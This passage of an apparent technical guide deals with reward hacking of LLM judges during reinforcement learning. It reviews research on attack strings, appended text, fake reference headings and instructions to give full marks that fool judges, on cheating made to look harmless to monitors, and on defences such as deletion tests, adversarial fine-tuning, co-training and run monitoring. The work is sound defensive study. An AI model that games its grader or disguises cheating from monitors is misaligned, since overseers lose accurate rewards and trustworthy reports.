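The check needs a judge with open weights or a developer who provides the attention scores, which rules out most commercial judges. Even with an open model, the commonly used fast attention code doesn't return these scores. In Kawasaki and Lee's tests, the slower code that does return them raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 GB for an input of 2,048 tokens. Keeping only the last token's scores would take less memory, but that isn't enough for a judge that reasons before grading. Some newer models also use ordinary attention in only some of their layers, so Gupta and Tembey could use only every fourth layer of Qwen3.6.

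Using the score as a penalty would be risky. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* also tested injections optimised to keep the focus score high. Attention Tracker missed 66% to 96% of these attacks on one benchmark and all of them on the other, and every attack it missed also controlled the model. A policy would be unlikely to write such text by chance, but a penalty would reward any milder change that also kept the score high.

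*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different kind of monitor, language models that watched for policies cheating on programming tests. Added explanations, comments and print statements made the cheating look harmless to these monitors. But any one feature could have a tiny effect. The correlation between a line announcing that all tests had passed and the monitor's accuracy was only −0.035. It is safer to use the focus score to choose which responses a person should read than to let it affect the reward.

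### Whether attention explains the verdict

Even a correct measurement of attention is weak evidence of what caused a verdict. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews two studies from 2019. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often had little effect on the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention could still have some value as an explanation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that this debate was mostly about older text classifiers, so it doesn't settle the question for judges.

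Experiments on judges suggest that some attention heads affect the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, switched off parts of 41 judges as they compared answers. Removing a few selected heads reduced the judges' bias towards an answer's position by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. A common method that estimates each component's contribution without removing it correlated only weakly (0.31) with the effects of removal. That method does not use attention weights, but the result shows that indirect measures can be misleading.

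*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) is the closest study to the proposed check. It planted single errors in news summaries and traced how two judges, Themis and Prometheus, arrived at a rating from 1 to 5. In the lower half of the network, attention compared the text and carried information about the error to the last token. In the upper half, feed-forward layers turned this information into a rating, and no single attention head mattered much. Attention weights can therefore show that a judge processed a passage, but not whether the passage counted for or against the response. The study kept only the summaries whose rating changed, so it did not cover errors that the judge missed, which matter most in reward hacking.

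### Deleting the passage

A more direct test is to delete the suspicious passage and grade the response again. In the train example, deleting the second train would lower the score from 8 to about 2, which would show that the passage had raised it. This test works with any judge, including commercial ones, and doesn't require choosing attention heads or thresholds. It also measures the rise in score that defines appended text.

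A lower score after deleting a passage doesn't by itself show that the passage was misleading, because deleting an honest and necessary step also lowers the score. If the policy repeats a claim ten times, deleting one copy may not change the score, so the tester has to delete them all. Deleting a passage also shortens the response, which may change the score on its own. The tester can check for this by replacing the passage with neutral text of the same length.

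Deletion also requires at least one extra grading per passage. With ten paragraphs per response, testing 1,000 responses takes at least 10,000 extra gradings. Attention could reduce this number by suggesting which paragraph to delete first. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a model to predict, from the attention weights of many heads, the effect of removing text, and reports results comparable to those of methods that need much more computation. A trainer could fit such a model to a few hundred deletion tests on the judge and check its predictions on other responses. If the model can't identify the paragraphs whose deletion changes the score, there is little reason to record attention.

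## Training the judge on adversarial examples

A trainer with access to the judge's weights can try to make the judge harder to mislead by fine-tuning it on misleading responses labelled with the right verdict. Deleting a passage can reveal that it misled the judge, but leaves the judge just as easy to mislead. Fine-tuning has worked well in experiments where misleading text replaces the answer, but there is much less evidence that it works when the text follows a wrong answer.

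### The procedure

1. Gather text that fools the judge, from tests before training, earlier training runs and search programs.
2. Set some kinds of text aside for the final test.
3. Attach the rest to answers known to be wrong, and label these responses as wrong.
4. Add correct answers, some of them with harmless extra text, and label them as correct.
5. Fine-tune the judge on the mixture, with the prompt it will have when it supplies the reward.
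6. Test it on the kinds of text set aside, and check that it still accepts correct answers.

The fourth step prevents a shortcut. If extra text appears only in wrong responses, the judge can learn to reject every response that has it, without checking the answer. For the train problem, these four examples make the second train useless as a clue:

| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| 72 km/h | Correct |
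| 72 km/h, followed by the second train | Correct |
| 75 km/h | Wrong |
| 75 km/h, followed by the second train | Wrong |

An instruction to the judge to give full marks has no honest use, so a trainer may prefer to label any answer that contains one as wrong, even if the answer is otherwise correct. This would also discourage the policy from writing such instructions.

The labels in step 3 should come from an answer key where possible, because the same text may also mislead a reference judge into labeling it correct, as it would have misled gpt-oss-120b with the false refusals. For essays, a trainer can delete a required point from a good essay, so that it certainly fails that criterion, and then add a claim that the essay covers the point.

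### Master-RM

Zhao and colleagues built their judge, Master-RM, from an existing dataset of 160,000 graded responses. They picked 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. These sentences typically state what has to be found, such as the median of some donations, but don't give the answer. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong and checked that none overlapped with the ten stock responses in their test. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined 180,000 examples.

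The table shows how often the judges accepted the ten stock responses, and their accuracy on two public benchmarks of ordinary answers. Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR was trained from the same starting model as the smaller Master-RM, using the 160,000 graded responses but not the 20,000 sentences.

| Judge | Average FPR | Highest FPR | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
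| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% | 80.2% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% | 82.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% | 84.4% | 0.90 |
| Master-RM-32B | 0.8% | 5.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% | 0.87 |

The added sentences did not clearly harm ordinary accuracy. But training on the ordinary graded responses alone had already cut the rate from 12.6% to 1.1%, and the added sentences lowered it further to 0.1%. The large initial drop is surprising because Qwen2.5-72B had labelled those ordinary responses, and it accepts the stock responses on two thirds of problems. This weakness may have had little effect because ordinary responses rarely consist only of a stock phrase.

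The benefit of the added sentences also seems narrow. Li and colleagues found that replacing the answer with strings from judges' own predictions fooled Master-RM-7B almost as often as it fooled Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR. Neither judge made an error in the append test, so that test can't show whether the added sentences helped. Zhao and colleagues point out that misleading cues may also come at the end of a response, such as a statement by the policy that it has checked its work, but they leave these to future research.

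### Balancing the kinds of attack

Li and colleagues trained each of three judges on 10,000 examples to help it resist attacks. Half were correct answers, most of them after a short lead-in such as "The answer is". The other half was split about equally among three types: an attack string alone, the answer to a different problem, and a stock sentence with an attack string in place of the answer. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter), which took 10 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 8.3 hours for one with 30 billion.

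To make the test harder, the researchers trained each judge on strings found with one model family and tested it on strings found with others. They trained Omni-Judge, which is based on Llama, on 265 strings found with Llama models and tested it on 572 found with Qwen and Gemma models. They first drew the training strings at random. Omni-Judge then rejected all the strings it had trained on, but its error rate on the unseen ones rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%. On mixed-subject questions, that rate rose from 34% to 72%, almost entirely because of strings that imitated the heading of the reference answer.

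The training pool had only two strings of this kind, so the researchers sorted the pool into nine mechanisms, including chat role markers, fake reference headings and short ordinary text, and drew from each equally often. A mechanism with two strings would then appear in about 370 of the 3,334 examples that contain an attack string, compared with about 25 if strings were drawn at random from the whole pool. The table shows error rates on unseen strings, where a problem counts as an error if any string in the pool works.

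| Judge | Before hardening | Random drawing | Balanced drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 30.4% | 32.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Balancing helped only Omni-Judge, whose training pool was the most lopsided. The researchers then searched again and found 3,954 new strings. On these, Omni-Judge's error rate was 12.3% after balanced drawing and 31% after random drawing. The Qwen3 judge, hardened with random drawing, had an error rate of 10.3%, up from 0.4% earlier. Part of this increase may be because the new pool was about nine times as large as the earlier one, and so had more chances to contain a string that fools the judge.

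Training on adversarial strings can also make a judge much worse. After training on 50 strings, most of them from two mechanisms, Omni-Judge had an error rate of 99.9% on unseen strings. With ten strings spread over all nine mechanisms, the rate was 4.0%, but with the ten most widely effective strings, it was 98.2%. With five strings, the rate was 1.3%, but the judge rejected 16.5% of correct answers. Li and colleagues trained only one adapter for each pool size, so chance may explain some of the differences. A trainer should fine-tune several copies of a judge and test each one before choosing.

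The hardened Omni-Judge accepted only 9 of 11,400 wrong answers that contained no attack string, so it had not learned to accept every answer without one. But it may have learned to reject every answer that contains one, which is the shortcut step 4 is meant to prevent. Its training examples never paired an attack string with a correct answer, and the researchers did not test whether it still accepts correct answers that contain attack strings.

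### Training a policy against a hardened judge

Li and colleagues also trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, using the Qwen3-30B judge as the reward. They did ten runs with hardening and ten without on each of two datasets. Each run had 500 steps of GRPO and produced 8,000 responses. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong answers. They checked whether each response was correct by automatically searching it for the reference answer, so the accuracy figures are rough.

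| | MATH, original judge | MATH, hardened judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, hardened judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong answers accepted (median run) | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Accepted answers that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |
| Policy's accuracy | 15.4% | 19.0% | 6.2% | 12.8% |

Most of the improvement came from rejecting empty responses. Over 20 runs each, the original judge accepted 11,594 empty responses and the hardened judge accepted 74. The hardening examples had focused on attack strings, so the judge evidently learned something more general. But simple code can also reject empty responses, and the number of other wrong answers accepted fell by less, from about 1,600 to about 610. Two of the ten MATH runs with the hardened judge also ended with responses averaging fewer than 30 words, so a run that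 avoids collapse by this definition may still be going badly.

These runs don't show that balancing helps during training, because the hardened judge was trained on randomly drawn strings. Omni-Judge did benefit from balancing, but its runs don't show this either, because the policy didn't exploit that judge even without hardening. Li and colleagues also never trained a larger policy against a hardened judge. In three runs with the original judge, a 7-billion-parameter policy got between 96 and 191 wrong answers accepted, below the threshold for collapse.

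### The verifier that supplied the answer

Five runs collapsed with General-Verifier as the judge. Training it to reject attack strings would probably not have prevented this, since those strings rarely fooled it. The judge made up missing answers, although its prompt included an instruction not to solve the question. A trainer can add unfinished solutions, labeled as wrong, to the fine-tuning examples, but it may also help to remove the information that lets the judge supply the missing answers.

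One option is to leave the question out of the judge's prompt. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted stock responses fell from 78.7% to 2.8% on competition mathematics problems, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended questions from many subjects. A judge also often needs to see an open-ended question to assess the answer.

Another option is to hide the correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for questions about images in which a language model only extracts the policy's answer, and code compares it with the correct one. The model is given neither the correct answer nor the image, so it can't copy the answer from either. But with a text question like the train problem, the model could still solve the problem itself and report its own answer, 72 km/h, as the policy's. Unfinished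 solutions are therefore useful training examples for an extractor as well.

### Updating the judge during training

A fixed set of examples becomes outdated as the policy changes. In *co-training*, the trainer updates the judge and the policy in turn, so that the judge keeps learning from recent responses. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, did this with a small reward model that reads the question, the correct answer and the response, and outputs a score. Each training step had two stages:

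1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
2. A rule-based checker picks a correct answer from the 16. Another language model rewrites it so that it reaches a wrong result, and the reward model learns to score the original above the rewritten version.

The reward model's loss for each pair is:

loss = −ln σ(score of correct answer − score of wrong answer)

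Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). If the correct answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1, the loss is 0.31. If the wrong one scores 3 instead, the loss is 1.31, so the update corrects that mistake much more strongly.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
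| Fixed reward model | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Co-trained reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy's reward jumped to nearly 1 around step 120 while its test accuracy fell. With co-training, the reward stayed around 0.5. The co-trained reward model's accuracy stayed close to 89.7% throughout, so the constant updates did not make it worse at ordinary grading.

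Co-training prevented the collapse, but the resulting policies were only about half a point better than those trained with the rule-based checker alone. The method also depends on that checker, which is right 96% of the time when it accepts an answer but recognises only 63% of correct answers. No such checker exists for essays. It is unclear why the method worked, because the wrong examples were rewritten solutions rather than text that had fooled the reward model. Perhaps the reward model's weaknesses changed too quickly for the policy to learn to exploit them.

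Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, looked for misleading text more directly by training an attacking policy to write responses that the target reward model scored highly but a second reward model scored low. In each round, they added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data as examples of bad answers and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. An ordinary policy could then train for three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model before reward hacking appeared.

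Some of the responses they found had random text in the middle, which resembles appended text more than a lone symbol does. But this search relies on the second reward model disagreeing with the first, so it would miss text that fools both, as the false refusals fooled judges from different developers.

#### When both settle on a new exploit

Updating the judge may not improve it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that policies and their graders often converge on shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. Suppose a reference judge labels the responses for each update, and adding a second solved problem fools it too. It will label the wrong answer of 75 km/h as correct when the second train problem accompanies it, and the update will make the training judge more willing to accept such responses. The policy will then write more of them,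 so the next update will contain more wrong labels. Both judges' scores will rise, and the judges will agree, even though the answers are wrong.

The problem is worse if the judge and the policy are the same model. *$V_1$* (2026) trains one model both to solve problems and to verify its own solutions. This training can collapse if the model learns to write obviously wrong solutions, which it can easily reject to earn the verification reward. To prevent this, *$V_1$* trains verification only on pairs that include at least one correct solution.

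A fixed reference outside the loop can limit this drift. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains a rubric-writing model on responses from the current policy, then trains the policy with those rubrics. The rubric writer earns reward for criteria that separate the current responses and for criteria that correctly order a fixed set of ranked responses. It therefore earns less for a rubric that favours the policy's newest exploit but misjudges the fixed set. However, a frozen language model decides whether each response meets the criteria, so text that misleads this model can keep working however good the rubric becomes.

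In the runs by Zhao, Kang and colleagues, updating the judge did not always prevent appended problems. A trainer who tries co-training should therefore keep some human-labelled responses that are never used to update either the judge or the model it grades. The trainer should also retest the judge on text that fooled its earlier versions, since later updates may bring an old weakness back.

### How much this helps against appended text

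The results are encouraging for responses that contain no answer, but they provide little evidence about how the judge handles a wrong answer followed by misleading text. Most of the training examples are responses such as the opening sentence of a solution or a lone attack string, which a judge can reject by noticing that the answer is missing. To reject the wrong answer of 75 km/h followed by text about the second train, the judge has to find the answer to the original question and ignore the rest.

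Li and colleagues did not run the append test on their hardened judges. The closest evidence is a smaller experiment that searched the hardened judges' own predictions for new weaknesses. They found none in Omni-Judge or the Qwen3 judge. Qwen2.5-7B-RLVR accepted 18 of 685 responses, and 15 of those had a wrong answer followed by a fake heading and a made-up reference answer that matched it. These 15 came from only three problems, so they don't give a reliable rate, but they show that hardening left the judge open to one kind of appended text. Li and colleagues regard this as a separate type of attack and think trainers should remove such text from the response before grading.

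Fine-tuning the judge on adversarial examples is much more useful if the protection carries over to other kinds of text. In the earlier table of four invented texts, fine-tuning that protects only against a second solved problem would work no better than a rule banning it, because the claim of success would spread next. But if the fine-tuning also cuts the judge's false-positive rate for the claim of success from 90% to 20%, the claim's exposure falls from 1.08% to 0.24%, and none of the four texts should spread within 300 steps.

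### A test on unseen kinds of text

To measure this carry-over, a trainer can fine-tune the judge on some kinds of appended text and test it on others. For example, the training set could contain second solved problems, passages of code and lists of alternative answers, and the test set could contain claims of success, false endings followed by praise, and invented requirements. Similar kinds should go in the same set. Claims of success resemble praise after a false ending, so if the judge were trained on the first, the second would hardly be new to it.

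Each test response should keep one of the policy's own wrong answers and add a distracting passage before it, after it or in the middle of the working. Retraining on distractor sentences worked far better when their positions varied, so the passage's position should vary across the training examples. The passages should also be as long as the ones policies write.

The test needs four versions of the same judge:

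- the original
- one fine-tuned on ordinary graded answers
- one fine-tuned on the same answers plus text that replaces an answer
- one fine-tuned on the same answers plus text added to wrong and correct answers

The second version is needed because ordinary grading practice accounted for most of the improvement in the Master-RM experiment. The last two versions should be trained on the same number of examples, and each fine-tuned version needs several training runs. If the third version does as well as the fourth on the unseen kinds of adversarial example, examples that replace the answer are enough.

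The original judge has to fail often enough for the test to measure an improvement. With 500 wrong answers, a measured flip rate of 12.5% has a 95% interval of about 10% to 16%, and a rate of 6% has an interval of about 4% to 8%, so the test could detect a drop from 12.5% to 6%. The trainer should also add the same passages to correct answers to check that the judge still accepts them.

Finally, short training runs can check whether the result holds when the policy adapts. The policy may never write the unseen kinds of text on its own, so the trainer can seed it with a few examples of each, as Lyu and colleagues did. The trainer can then train identical copies of the policy against the original and the hardened judge. If the policy learns to exploit an unseen kind with the original judge but not with the hardened one, the fine-tuning has protected the run against text it did not cover.

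## Watching a training run and responding

A judge can pass every test and still fail on text the tests didn't include, so a trainer also has to watch the run. The training reward is a poor guide because it rises both when the policy improves and when it exploits the judge. The trainer needs a second measurement that isn't used in the reward, and a way to find the text responsible when the two diverge.

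### What to log

The most useful thing to log is a reference judge's score on a fixed set of held-out questions. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) recorded this score every 20 steps while training Qwen3-8B on medical questions with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, was the reference judge. Both judges' scores rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

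The direction of the two curves matters more than the distance between them. A reference judge that is always stricter gives lower scores throughout, but that alone can't make its score fall while the other rises. A reference judge might still start to give lower scores to a legitimate new style, so the trainer should read responses from before and after the peak. In the science run, the late responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

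If the questions have an answer key, a script can provide the second measurement. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained small Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, with the model judging its own answers without a reference. Neither the judge nor the training used the answer key. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, but accuracy stayed at about 20%. The size of this gap follows from the judge's two error rates:

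acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is 84% accurate can inflate its acceptance rate by at most 16 points. When Zhou let a model with about this accuracy reason before answering, the gap was only 9 points. The gap can grow larger on hard questions, where more answers are wrong, so those questions need the closest watching.

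The table lists other quantities that cost almost nothing to record.

| What to log | Warning sign | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | A sudden change in either direction | A different mix of questions |
| Share of tokens after the final answer | A steady rise | The policy has started to check its answers |
| Training reward | A jump much larger than any before it | New data, or a change to the judge's software |
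| Groups in which every response gets full marks | A rapid rise | The questions have become easy |

Response length alone can be misleading. Yang and colleagues' policy wrote longer and longer responses, Zhao and colleagues' responses shrank to a few words, and the wrong answers that fooled Zhou's judge became slightly shorter while still looking like ordinary solutions. A more specific measure is the share of a response's tokens that come after the answer. If a response has 100 tokens up to the answer and 150 after it, the share is 60%. This measure misses text added before the answer, and it doesn't apply to responses without an answer, such as refusals, so the trainer should count those separately.

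### Following individual criteria

With rubrics, a trainer can follow individual criteria as well as total scores. Mahmoud and colleagues graded responses to 300 test questions every 25 steps and picked out the criteria that the training judge had rejected at one checkpoint but accepted at the next. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same criteria. The *exploitation rate* is the share of the new credit that all three panel models reject:

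exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

For example, the rubric on the pH of water has criteria worth 10, 9 and 4 points. Suppose the training judge accepts only the 10-point criterion at step 100 but all three at step 125, which adds 13 points of new credit. If the whole panel rejects the 9-point criterion and at least one model accepts the 4-point one, the rate is 9 / 13 = 69%. The rate counts only new credit because that shows what training is currently teaching the policy. It probably understates the problem, because a criterion is left out of the numerator if even one panel model wrongly accepts it.

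This rate climbed with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge but not with gpt-oss-120b. In medicine, it climbed by about the same amount for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, also led to a better policy. On HealthBench, a public medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

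A panel of leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no judge, the *self-internalization gap*. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses per question with the rubric in its prompt. The trainer then calculates how probable the policy finds these responses with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with the rubric

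The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy, which can't see the rubric, learns to write what it would write if it could. In all four main runs, the gap moved closely with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap and the panel's score both peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of each other, while the training judge's score kept rising almost to the end. A trainer could use the gap to decide when to stop, but not to identify the text at fault.

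Even a good judge can't make up for an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the panel preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of questions when grading with the rubric, but preferred the starting policy's responses on 78.4% when grading without it. The trained policy covered more points, but its responses were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for containing something, which encourages a policy to add material. The trainer should therefore also compare some responses without the rubric.

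### When both judges share a weakness

A reference judge can't expose text that fools it too, and the false refusals in Liu and colleagues' runs fooled judges from different developers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. They used the average correlation between the judges' errors, ρ, to estimate how many independent judges would provide the same amount of information:

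effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The errors of ten judges built from five small open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

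Suppose two judges each accept 20% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of wrong answers. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both accept 0.04 + 0.56 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 13%. Training can increase this share, because a policy that needs both judges' approval is rewarded for wrong answers that both accept.

Zhou's results show such an overlap. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that accepted an answer only if all three agreed still accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers, up from 44% before training. Using the panel as the reward did not solve the problem. Having the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's worked much better, cutting the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. Judges can also share a reluctance to accept correct answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a doubt shared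 by several judges can become a refusal in the trained model, and that combining the judges preserves the doubt.

A trainer can look for a reference judge with different weaknesses. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing six leading models with the five small ones, which gave an effective number of 3.8 independent judges. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different developers. The test used ordinary pairs of responses, so the correlations between judges may differ on text from a policy that exploits its judge.

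### The deletion test

The deletion test described earlier for single passages also works on a whole checkpoint, and it does not depend on a second judge. In an invented example, the reward has jumped in a run on questions like the train problem, and many responses now continue after the answer. The trainer takes three steps:

1. Draw 200 responses at random from the latest checkpoint and grade them whole, with the training judge's usual prompt and settings.
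2. Cut everything after the final answer and grade the responses again.
3. Mark each answer as right or wrong with the answer key, or by hand.

| | Responses | Accepted whole | Accepted after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 58 | 56 |
| Wrong answers | 140 | 92 | 10 |
| All answers | 200 | 150 (75%) | 66 (33%) |

Only 30% of the answers are correct, but the judge accepts 75% of the full responses. When the text after the answer is removed, the judge accepts 33%, which is close to the share that are correct. Its false-positive rate falls from 66% to 7%, so the removed text causes most of the errors. With 200 responses, each acceptance rate has a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points, far less than the 42-point drop.

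Other results would point to other causes:

| Accepted whole | Accepted after the cut | Truly correct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 30% | Text after the answer misleads the judge |
| 75% | 73% | 30% | The judge is wrong about something that the cut leaves in place, such as the formatting or a convincing mistake |
| 75% | 52% | 30% | Text after the answer misleads the judge, and so does something else |
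| 75% | 74% | 72% | The judge is grading well |
| 75% | 40% | 72% | The cut removes honest explanations that the judge wants to see |
| 50% | 70% | 72% | The judge marks down correct answers for what follows them |

As with single passages, the cut can also remove honest work. A policy may state 72 km/h and then show that 180 / 2.5 = 72, and a judge that expects working may reject the bare number. A drop like the one from 75% to 40% in the table can therefore come from an exploit or from the loss of honest working, and the trainer can tell which by checking the true correctness of the answers. If the cut removed honest working, most of the lost acceptances would be for correct answers. In the worked example, 82 of the net loss of 84 are for wrong ones.

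Without an answer key, the trainer can run the same test on saved responses from the starting policy. If removing the suspicious text lowers the starting policy's acceptance rate by 5 points and the latest checkpoint's by 42, honest explanations are unlikely to account for the whole 42-point drop. Someone should still read a few dozen of the responses that the judge accepted before the cut and rejected after it. If the suspicious text comes before the answer, the trainer can grade only the answer.

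### Diagnosing a real jump

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a similar investigation. Su's team trained each of four models with four different mixes of rewards, and one of the 16 runs behaved strangely. In that run, Qwen3-4B learned from GPT-4o's verdicts on its answers to questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. GPT-4o's prompt included the correct answer to each question. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. The model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% within a few hundred more.

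Su first checked whether the responses contained the reference answer or its main words. In a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of responses, but only 6.7% matched the reference. Before training, 8.0% had matched, so training had not made the answers more accurate. Su does not explain why the fixed sample scored so far below the 95% on the training curve. Word matching can also miss a correct paraphrase, but this limitation applied equally to every model.

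The next check was whether the high score came from random variation in the grading. GPT-4o graded the same responses five times, and its acceptance rate stayed between 32% and 34%. Across SimpleQA and HotpotQA, 95% to 97% of responses got the same verdict every time. The high score was therefore not due to chance, though repeated grading can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes consistently.

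The model's responses had many headings, bullet points, bold phrases and labelled sections. To isolate the effect of this style, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat other models' responses without changing the answers. The starting model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, and to 20.0% when GPT-5 did the reformatting. GPT-4o and GPT-5 may have corrected some answers, and comparing the reformatted answers with the reference answers again would have shown whether they did. The results for the affected model are less clear, since its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o reformatted its responses but fell by 1.3 points when GPT-5 did.

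This exploit was a formatting style that ran through the whole response, so cutting the text after the answer would probably have made little difference. The result would look like the case in the table above where the judge accepts 75% before the cut and 73% after.

Su's team later replaced the long judge prompt and its many worked examples with a five-line prompt, and has not seen the problem since. The new prompt may not be the reason, because the team also changed the sampling settings and used the new judge for evaluation as well as training. Also, 15 of the 16 original runs had been fine with the old judge, so the problem might not have recurred anyway. Repeating the affected run several times with each prompt, and grading all the results in the same way, would show whether the prompt made the difference.

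### Stop, search, repair, restart

Once the trainer has confirmed that the reward is wrong, the first step is to stop the run, because more training can make the model worse. Yang and colleagues' medical policy had a lower reference score at step 600 than at step 240. The trainer should save the responses, the verdicts and the exact judge prompt for use in the later steps.

The second step is to find the first affected checkpoint. A single suspicious response isn't enough to identify it, because the policy may have written such text before training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and colleagues looked for the step where the reward diverged from a clean score that excluded the planted bonus and the rewarded feature was also common among high-scoring responses. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and chose the step that came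 up most often. This method produced the six starting steps in the earlier table of rewarded features.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches for the step where a shortcut first appears, using only the questions, rubrics, responses and visible scores. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut, counts how often it appears, and narrows down the step. The better of the agent's two versions came within 16 steps of the start in five runs. In the sixth, where the shortcut was a strict layout that spread slowly, it was 82 steps late. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the shortcut in three of the six runs. Each run had only one planted weakness, so a real run with several would probably be harder to diagnose.

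A trainer can do a similar search by hand. A 600-step run with a checkpoint every 20 steps has 30 checkpoints, so five deletion tests are enough to find the first affected one, provided that each test halves the range and the exploit persists once it appears.

The third step is to repair the judge, and the repair depends on the cause. If text after the answer misleads the judge, code can remove that text or reject the response. If formatting misleads it, code can convert responses to plain text before grading. If the judge accepts convincing mistakes, the trainer may need a stronger judge or one that solves the question first. The trainer should then regrade the saved responses to check that the repaired judge rejects the wrong answers it used to accept without rejecting more correct ones. The trainer should also recalculate the exposure of other known texts, since the model can switch to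 another text when one is blocked. A KL penalty is no substitute for a repair, because Liu and colleagues' policy hacked its judge at every penalty weight they tried.

Finally, the trainer restarts from a checkpoint before the first affected one, preferably one or two checkpoints further back. Continuing from the latest checkpoint may not work even with a perfect judge. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and end with a second solved problem, the repaired judge rejects them all, so the policy learns nothing from that question. The policy may also have lost skills. In Wang and colleagues' medical runs, the HealthBench score rose from 42.8 to 47.4 after training without a planted weakness, but fell from 42.8 to 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

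If the judge grades with a rubric, the restarted run can also use *rubric dropout*. At each step, Yang and colleagues removed a random set of criteria from the reward, the same set for every response to a given question. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's average reference score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropping 60% lowered the medicine score slightly.

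Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a block raised the reference score by another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Dropout only slowed the decline, though. The science policy's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Nearly all settings had only one run. Dropout is also unlikely to help much against a claim of success that makes the judge accept every criterion, because such a claim works whichever criteria remain.

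### Penalising or dropping flagged responses

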